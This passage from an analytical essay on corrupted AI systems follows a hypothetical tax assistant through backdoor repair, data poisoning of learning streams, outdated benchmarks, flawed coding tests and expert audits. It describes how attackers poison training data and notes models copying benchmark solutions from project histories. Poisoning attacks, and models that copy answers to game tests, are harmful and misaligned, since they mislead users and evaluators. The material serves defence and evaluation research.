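This method relies on good and bad training making roughly separate changes to the weights that add together, so that an owner can subtract the bad change and keep the good one. In tests on image classifiers, it recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels and nearly eliminated backdoors with little damage to other behaviour. It needed no clean examples, and the corrupted examples didn't have to come from the model's training data.

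The owner doesn't have to find the bad documents to use this method, but does have to know roughly what they taught in order to imitate them. The tax company could write new documents that give the allowance as 12,000, train a copy of the assistant on them and subtract the change. But it would do this only if it already suspected that 12,000 was wrong. Even then, weakening the wrong figure would restore 10,000 only if the assistant had also learned the correct figure.

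### What repair does to a healthy model

The comparison with hand washing holds only if repair does no harm to an uncorrupted model. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) tested this on image classifiers. They compared four existing repair methods with their own, which first looks for signs of a backdoor and makes a small change only if it finds them. Every method had access to a set of clean examples 5% the size of the training data.

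| Method | Attack success after repair | Accuracy after repairing a backdoored model | Accuracy lost by a healthy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 8.3% | 54.6% | 20 to 31 points on average for I-BAU and NAD |
| NAD | 12.7% | 64.5% | as above |
| ANP | 32.2% | 76.9% | little |
| Fine-Pruning | 32.6% | 72.6% | little |
| Arazzi and Nocera | 19.9% | 78.2% | 2.7 points on average after a false alarm |

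The methods that removed most of the backdoor also did the most damage to healthy models. One healthy model fell below 10% accuracy on a ten-class test, no better than guessing. The methods that spared healthy models left about a third of attacks working.

The check in Arazzi and Nocera's method raised false alarms on 12 of 48 healthy models, and the worst affected lost 4.7 points. Suppose the tax company thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a backdoor. If these figures applied, the assistant would have a 90% chance of being healthy and losing 20 points or more to a thorough repair done without the check. With the check, a healthy assistant would lose about 0.7 points on average, since only a quarter of healthy models set off the repair.

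However, checking first again requires detecting the fault. On one set of images, the method included the backdoor's target among its suspects 96% of the time when the attacker had poisoned 20% of the data, but only 42% of the time at 1%. The attacks on language models described above poisoned far smaller shares of the data. These results also come from small image classifiers, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to language models. The trade-off may well carry over, because a repair made without knowing where the fault is has to change a great deal that was working.

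### An experiment that would settle the question

In most of these studies, the researchers knew what fault they had planted, and usually the same team also designed the repair and measured its success. A fairer experiment would give these three tasks to separate teams.

One team would train a set of language models, some with a hidden fault and some without. The faults would include backdoors, single false facts such as a wrong allowance, and misbehaviour that appears only in agent tasks. Corrupted data would make up anywhere from a few parts per million to more than half of the training data. For each corrupted model, the team would also train a twin on the same data without the corruption.

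A repair team would receive the models without being told which were faulty or how. It would have a small trusted sample and a fixed amount of computing, and before its repairs were tested it would state which models it believed it had cleaned. A third team, which knew the faults, would then measure how often each one still appeared and how much the repair had reduced ordinary accuracy. It would also compare each repaired model with its clean twin to see how close the repair came to the result of sound training.

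If the repair removed faults that the repair team had failed to trigger, and left the healthy models nearly unchanged, that would be strong evidence that repair can reach corruption that tests miss. If it removed only the faults the team had found, the pessimists would be right that current methods can't do this. The result may well differ by type of fault. For example, repair might remove backdoors but leave false facts.

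The experiment would need many models. If a repair removed all of 20 hidden backdoors, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. The organisers would also have to publish the repair method and repeat the exercise with a new team planting faults designed to survive it. Success against attackers who had never seen the method would be weak evidence that it works against attackers who had.

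## What can serve as a reference when the truth changes quickly

A team that plants faults in a model knows the right answers, and those answers stay right throughout the experiment. The tax company has neither advantage. If its assistant refuses a home-office deduction that the company's handbook still lists, the assistant may be corrupted, or the legislature may have abolished the deduction since the handbook came out.

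When the assistant and the handbook disagree, which one is more likely to be wrong depends on how often each makes errors. Suppose 3% of the assistant's answers are wrong and the handbook was fully correct a year ago. The legislature changes 12% of the rules each year, so about 12% of the handbook is now out of date. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the assistant alone is wrong on 0.03 × 0.88, or 2.6%, of questions, and the handbook alone is wrong on 0.12 × 0.97, or 11.6%. The handbook is wrong in about four out of five of these disagreements. If it were only a month old, the assistant would be wrong in about three out of four.

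The year-old handbook is much more useful against large-scale corruption. If 40% of the assistant's answers are wrong, the assistant is the one that is wrong in about five out of six disagreements with the handbook. An old reference can therefore be good enough to start a repair, but once the repair has made the assistant wrong less often than the handbook, most corrections towards the handbook introduce errors.

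### Facts with dates

Dating every answer removes some of this confusion. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) treats a fact as a list of answers, each with a start date and an end date. The answer to "Who governs Pennsylvania?" is Wolf for some years and Shapiro for later ones, so the question is incomplete without a date.

Such a list also helps to explain a wrong answer. Suppose the tax allowance was 9,500 in 2024, 10,000 in 2025 and 10,500 in 2026. An assistant that gives 10,000 in 2026 has probably missed a change. If it gives 12,000, which wasn't the allowance in any of those years, drift can't be the explanation, and the company should look for bad data or an invented answer. This comparison is less informative when the wrong answer was once right, because an attacker could teach the assistant an old figure.

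Elbadry and colleagues also trained a simple detector to find outdated knowledge in the internal activity of six language models. They used 3,511 dated questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. The detector separated facts that had changed since a model's training from those that had not, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. Methods that look for uncertainty or signs of a false answer scored between 0.49 and 0.57, so a model's confidence is almost no help in judging whether its answer is out of date.

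A model can't contain information about a change that happened after its training. The detector presumably picks up signs that the stored answer is too old for the date in the question. Those signs can show which answers someone should look up, but they can't supply the new ones. The detector also learned from Wikidata, a public database that records when each person held a post, so somebody had to keep a dated reference before the detector could be trained.

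### Benchmarks that age

Most benchmarks record one answer to each question without recording how long it stays true. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a program to look up current answers online to the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks dating from 2017 to 2023. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the recorded answers to these questions no longer matched the current ones. For example, one benchmark from 2023 still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

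These percentages cover only questions whose answers can change, and they are probably too high. In a manual check, the lookup program was right about 90% of the time. If each of its mistakes produced a false mismatch, the lowest figure would fall from 24% to about 15%. Lookup errors may also have inflated the 64% figure, which comes from a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, where even random answers would produce a mismatch only half the time. A benchmark's age alone was a poor guide to its percentage, since the benchmark with the lowest figure was released within two months of the one with 64%.

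Jiang and colleagues counted how often a model lost a mark for giving the current answer because the benchmark had an outdated one. Across eight models, this happened on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o-mini, one of the more up-to-date models, lost the most marks this way on four of the five benchmarks.

An outdated benchmark can even rank a worse assistant above a better one. If the tax company tests two assistants on a year-old benchmark, one that is fully up to date scores 88%, while one that has not been updated since the benchmark was written scores 100%. If the company used this test to choose between repairing its assistant and restoring last year's copy, it would restore the old copy.

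Giving a system an outdated document can do similar damage. One benchmark supplies a passage with each question. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the benchmark's recorded answers. With the passage, they matched the recorded answers 12.2 points more often than current facts. An assistant that looks up every answer in an old handbook could be less accurate than one that relies on what it has learned.

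### Telling drift from an attack

Some systems stay current by learning continuously from a stream of new data. Their owners use programs called drift detectors to decide when to retrain them. A common type compares the system's recent error rate with its earlier one and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The owner then trains a replacement on the newest data. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) point out in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* that most such methods assume that the change is harmless and that updating the system will fix it.

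*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the tax assistant relearns every week from advisers' notes. In a quiet month, an attacker could submit hundreds of notes that give the allowance as 12,000. The detector would report a change, and the assistant would learn the false figure.

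Real change gives the attacker another opportunity. When the legislature raises the allowance from 10,000 to 10,500, the attacker could submit notes that repeat the old figure. The assistant would then receive contradictory evidence and adapt slowly or not at all. Even false notes that the advisers recognise can do harm, because checking them takes time that could have been spent on real changes.

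Isolated false records sometimes stand out as unusual. Korycki and Krawczyk consider a coherent set much more dangerous, because its records support one another as real data would, and filters for unusual data miss them. Their detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and checks its errors for a trend. They designed its training to limit the influence of poisoned records, but they expect an attacker to supply only a small part of the stream, while real change becomes more common over time.

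That expectation fails when corruption is large-scale. As in the mirror-world proof, the notes would look the same whether the legislature had set the allowance at 12,000 or an attacker had written all the notes. Somebody therefore has to check a source outside the stream, such as the published statute.

The company could gain time for this by holding new data for four weeks before the assistant learns from it. This defence against poisoning leaves few answers out of date only when the truth changes slowly. With 12% of rules changing each year, about 1% of the assistant's answers would be out of date. If 12% changed every week, about 40% would be.

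### How many recent tests to use

An owner without a list of changes can still check random answers throughout the year and estimate the system's current accuracy from the most recent checks. Using only a few checks makes the estimate noisy, but using many includes some made when the law was different.

Let r be the number of recent checks the company uses. The typical sampling error is at most 0.5/√r. If accuracy can change by at most D between one check and the next, old checks can add an error of up to r × D. The total is therefore at most about

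0.5/√r + rD

The total error is smallest when r = (1/(4D))<sup>2/3</sup>, where r is the number of checks used and D is the staleness each check adds. If D is 0.0001, the best r is about 184. The sampling error is then 3.7 percentage points and the staleness 1.8, for a total of 5.5. Using more checks would reduce the sampling error but increase the staleness by more.

At the best r, the total error is 0.75 × (4D)<sup>1/3</sup>, so it doubles if the truth changes eight times as fast. The company can reduce D by checking more often, because less changes between checks. The figures below assume that the assistant's accuracy can shift by 12 points a year.

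| Checks a year | Adviser's time at 20 minutes a check | Recent checks to use | Period they cover | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 hours | 46 | 16 weeks | 11.1 points |
| 1,200 | 400 hours | 184 | 8 weeks | 5.5 points |
| 9,600 | 3,200 hours | 737 | 4 weeks | 2.8 points |

Halving the error takes eight times as many checks, rather than the four times needed for a fixed truth. The company also has to repeat this work every year, because the old checks expire. These are worst-case figures. If accuracy changes steadily, the average check is only about half as old as the oldest, so the 5.5 points fall to about 4.4, but halving the error still takes eight times as many checks.

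In the early 1990s, Helmbold and Long, and also Bartlett, studied how well a program can learn while the truth slowly changes. The calculation above requires the company to know D, but *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents a method that works without being given the size of the drift and makes almost as few errors as one that is given it. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) develops this approach for data that falls into separate categories and estimates the statistical error from the data itself.

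These methods don't remove the danger of poisoning, because a method that adapts well to observations will also adapt to ones an attacker has written.

Dates are much more helpful. If the company knows which rules have changed, it can discard only the checks on those rules and keep the other 88% from the past year. The eightfold increase applies to an owner who knows that some old checks are out of date but not which ones.

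### References with faults of their own

A reference can also be wrong from the start. Until recently, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of how well AI systems fix software bugs. Each task describes a real problem from a public project, and hidden tests check the system's solution. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not consistently solved. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some hidden tests, for example, required a function name that wasn't in the task description, so they rejected working solutions.

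The flawed tasks amount to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. The best systems were then failing about 19% of tasks, so faults in the benchmark could account for many of those failures. But a newer model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case its reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which were evidently in its training data. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their recorded solutions.

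Errors in a reference can help reveal leaked answers. A system that works out its own answers should disagree with the reference where the reference is wrong. If it keeps repeating the reference's mistakes, it has probably learned from the reference or from a shared source. The tax company could leave a few harmless errors in a private copy of its benchmark and check whether a supplier's assistant repeats them.

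OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents supervised by humans found 200 broken tasks, while software engineers found 249. Both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could not have found faults in the rest. In a reply to the online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reader who had separately audited the full set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

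By then, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system can reach that score only by passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. Copying may also have raised the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

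The problem is older than language models. Researchers used ImageNet throughout the 2010s to compare image classifiers, but many of its photographs show several objects and had only one label. In 2020, researchers relabelled its test images. A year later, Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels in ten popular benchmarks and showed that even a small share of such errors could substantially change the ranking of models.

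### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Checking thousands of questions by hand takes a lot of work, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers of many models to decide which questions an expert should review. The method starts from the usual practice of summarising each model with one average score, which makes sense only if the questions measure a single ability. In that case, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(θ − z), where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

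Under this formula, better models are more likely to answer any given question correctly. If weaker models tend to get a question right and stronger ones tend to get it wrong, the question is probably faulty. Truong and colleagues therefore flag a question when getting it right is negatively correlated with scores on the other questions, or less positively correlated than expected. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

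Some of the faults were trivial. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a grading program that accepted "$5" but marked "5 dollars" wrong. Faults can still have large effects when strong models get nearly everything else right. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid. After other researchers revised the set, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-to-last to second place.

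The method should also find some outdated questions, because newer models tend to be stronger and more likely to give the current answer. But it can't find a mistake that the models share with the answer key, because the question will look easy and valid. It can also wrongly flag good questions when a benchmark measures several abilities. For example, a model trained mainly on tax law may do well on tax questions and badly on everything else, which would make the tax questions look suspicious.

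### Sources that copy the system

An AI system's errors can spread into the references used to check it. Suppose the tax assistant wrongly gives the allowance as 12,000. A client repeats the figure on a forum, a journalist uses it in an article, and the writer of a guide copies it from the article. An adviser who checks the assistant against all three sources will find that they agree with it, but only because their figure came from the assistant.

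Copying makes it difficult to find a reference that is both current and independent of the assistant. A guide written before the assistant existed can't have copied from it, but that guide is out of date, and the faster the truth changes, the less useful it is. A guide from last week may be current but may also contain the assistant's mistakes. The company can have both only if it can trace a recent claim to a source that did not depend on the assistant, such as the statute.

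AI systems can also damage a reference while they maintain it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on a series of reversible edits to real documents from 52 professional fields. For example, a model had to split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. Perfect editing would restore the original document, so the researchers could measure damage without writing reference answers.

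After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost or altered about 25% of the content on average, and all 19 averaged about 50%. The damage built up from a few severe errors. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models preserved the documents almost perfectly, but even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving four of the models basic editing tools made their results about six points worse.

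Newer models may do better, and an owner would rarely put one document through 20 demanding edits without looking at it. But a company that lets an AI system update its handbook every week could end up with errors that have nothing to do with the law. Saving each version would at least let the company see which edit introduced them.

### Five kinds of reference compared

When the truth changes quickly, a good reference should be independent of the AI system, up to date, broad enough to cover the system's work, and affordable. No common kind of reference has all four properties.

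| Reference | Independence from the system | Freshness | Coverage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated primary records | High, unless the system helps to write them | Current on publication | Matters that somebody officially records | Interpretation |
| Outcomes that arrive later | Usually high | Delayed | Decisions with visible results | Waiting |
| Logical consistency | Low | Always current | Answers that a rule connects | Very little |
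| Tasks with answers known by construction | High | As recent as the material used | Skills more than facts | Designing and scoring the tasks |
| Answers revised through audit | Moderate | As recent as the last audit | Claims for which evidence exists | Expert time |

For the tax company, dated primary records are clearly the best reference, because a statute sets the allowance and the date it takes effect. Most fields have no equivalent record. A medical journal, for example, can only report evidence about whether a treatment works. Even in tax law, somebody has to decide how a general rule applies to an unusual client.

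Outcomes can test such judgements. If the assistant approves a deduction and the tax authority rejects it 18 months later, the company learns that the advice was probably wrong. By then, about 17% of the rules may have changed, so the outcome is better evidence about the old assistant than about the current one. Outcomes also don't reveal when the assistant wrongly refuses a deduction, because the client never claims it and the authority never rules on it. An accepted return doesn't prove the advice was right either, because the authority may not have examined it closely.

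Consistency checks never go out of date, because two contradictory answers can't both be right under any version of the law. They are most useful just after a change. If the legislature redefines "employee", dozens of related answers should change together. An assistant that has learned the new definition but still applies the old one to pensions will contradict itself. An assistant that has missed the change completely may still give consistent answers, so these checks may not catch it.

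A tester who constructs a task knows the answer in advance. The round trips of Laban and colleagues work this way, and a tester can make new ones from today's documents at any time. But round trips measure whether a model preserves a document, so a ledger that starts with a wrong amount gets full marks if it comes back unchanged. A model could also score well by making no edit in either direction, so the researchers checked that the models were attempting the tasks. General measures of similarity, including another AI model's judgement, missed many important changes, so the team wrote a separate scoring program for each field.

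### Answers that people can revise

The remaining approach is to treat recorded answers as possibly wrong and give people a procedure for changing them. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this on claims from long research reports written by AI systems. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields, and mixed in hidden test claims whose correct verdicts they already knew. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

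The specialists then compared their verdicts with those of an AI agent. When the agent disagreed with a recorded verdict, it had to supply evidence, and the specialist changed the verdict only if that evidence was stronger. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%.

About four in five of the hidden claims contained errors, most of them planted, so the 60.8% mainly reflects how often specialists overlook mistakes and is weaker evidence of their accuracy on ordinary claims. The specialists also saw the same claims several times, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, the agents' evidence seems to have helped. Specialists switched to the right verdict 80% of the time when they were wrong and the agent was right, and switched to a wrong one about one time in six when they were right and the agent was wrong.

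That last figure matters if the agent may be corrupt, because the agents in this experiment were making honest mistakes, and an agent trained to win arguments might mislead people more often. Errors that the expert and agent share can also go unnoticed. In 11.2% of cases on the hidden claims, both were wrong and the verdict stayed wrong. An audit triggered only by disagreement will also miss an outdated answer that the agent believes, so the company should set a review date for each recorded answer.

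Experts spent more than 400 hours on the benchmark's 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes a claim. On the main test portion, the first round took about two-thirds of the time because later rounds covered only the disputed claims. Huang and colleagues found that AI agents could also act as auditors, so frequent updates would need less expert time. But repeated changes may gradually fit the benchmark to the agents' tendencies, so the researchers plan to bring experts back whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. Each score is tied to a numbered version of the benchmark, so later readers can tell which answers a system had to match.

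### When people dispute whether there is a truth

Audits depend on evidence that could settle a dispute, and some questions put to the tax assistant have no such evidence. For example, a client may ask whether it is wrong to use a loophole that lawmakers never intended. Statutes can show that the loophole is legal, but not whether using it is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, a reference on fairness can be mistaken in the same way as a reference on tax allowances, although there is no agreed way to check it. Others think moral judgements express attitudes or depend on a society's standards. On either of these views, there may be no single correct answer for a corrupted system to depart from.

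Corruption can still have a clear meaning, because the definition used here compares a system's behaviour with what its makers intended. If the company decided that its assistant should mention the ethical objections to a loophole, and poisoned data taught it to hide them, the assistant is corrupt whether or not moral truths exist. The company can test for this by comparing the assistant's answers with a dated record of its decision. It can also use a survey to check whether the assistant describes the public's views accurately. Neither reference shows that the company or the public is right.

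The difficulty is greatest when values change. In 1850, most people in power would have thought an adviser who supported votes for women badly mistaken, and a benchmark of accepted opinion would have marked that adviser wrong. A moral realist can say that the benchmark was wrong and later generations corrected it, while someone who denies moral truth can say only that standards changed, or that people came to prefer the new ones after further thought. Restoring an old system whenever its moral judgements shift would prevent improvement along with corruption, but accepting every shift as progress would leave the owner with no protection against an attacker who changes the system's values gradually.

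People who disagree about moral truth may still agree on a procedure for changing a system's values. They could require the owner to announce each change, give reasons and let the people affected object before it takes effect. A shift caused by poisoned ratings would then count as corruption even if some people liked the result. The owner could check whether a change followed the procedure, but people would then dispute who should have a say and how much their objections should count.
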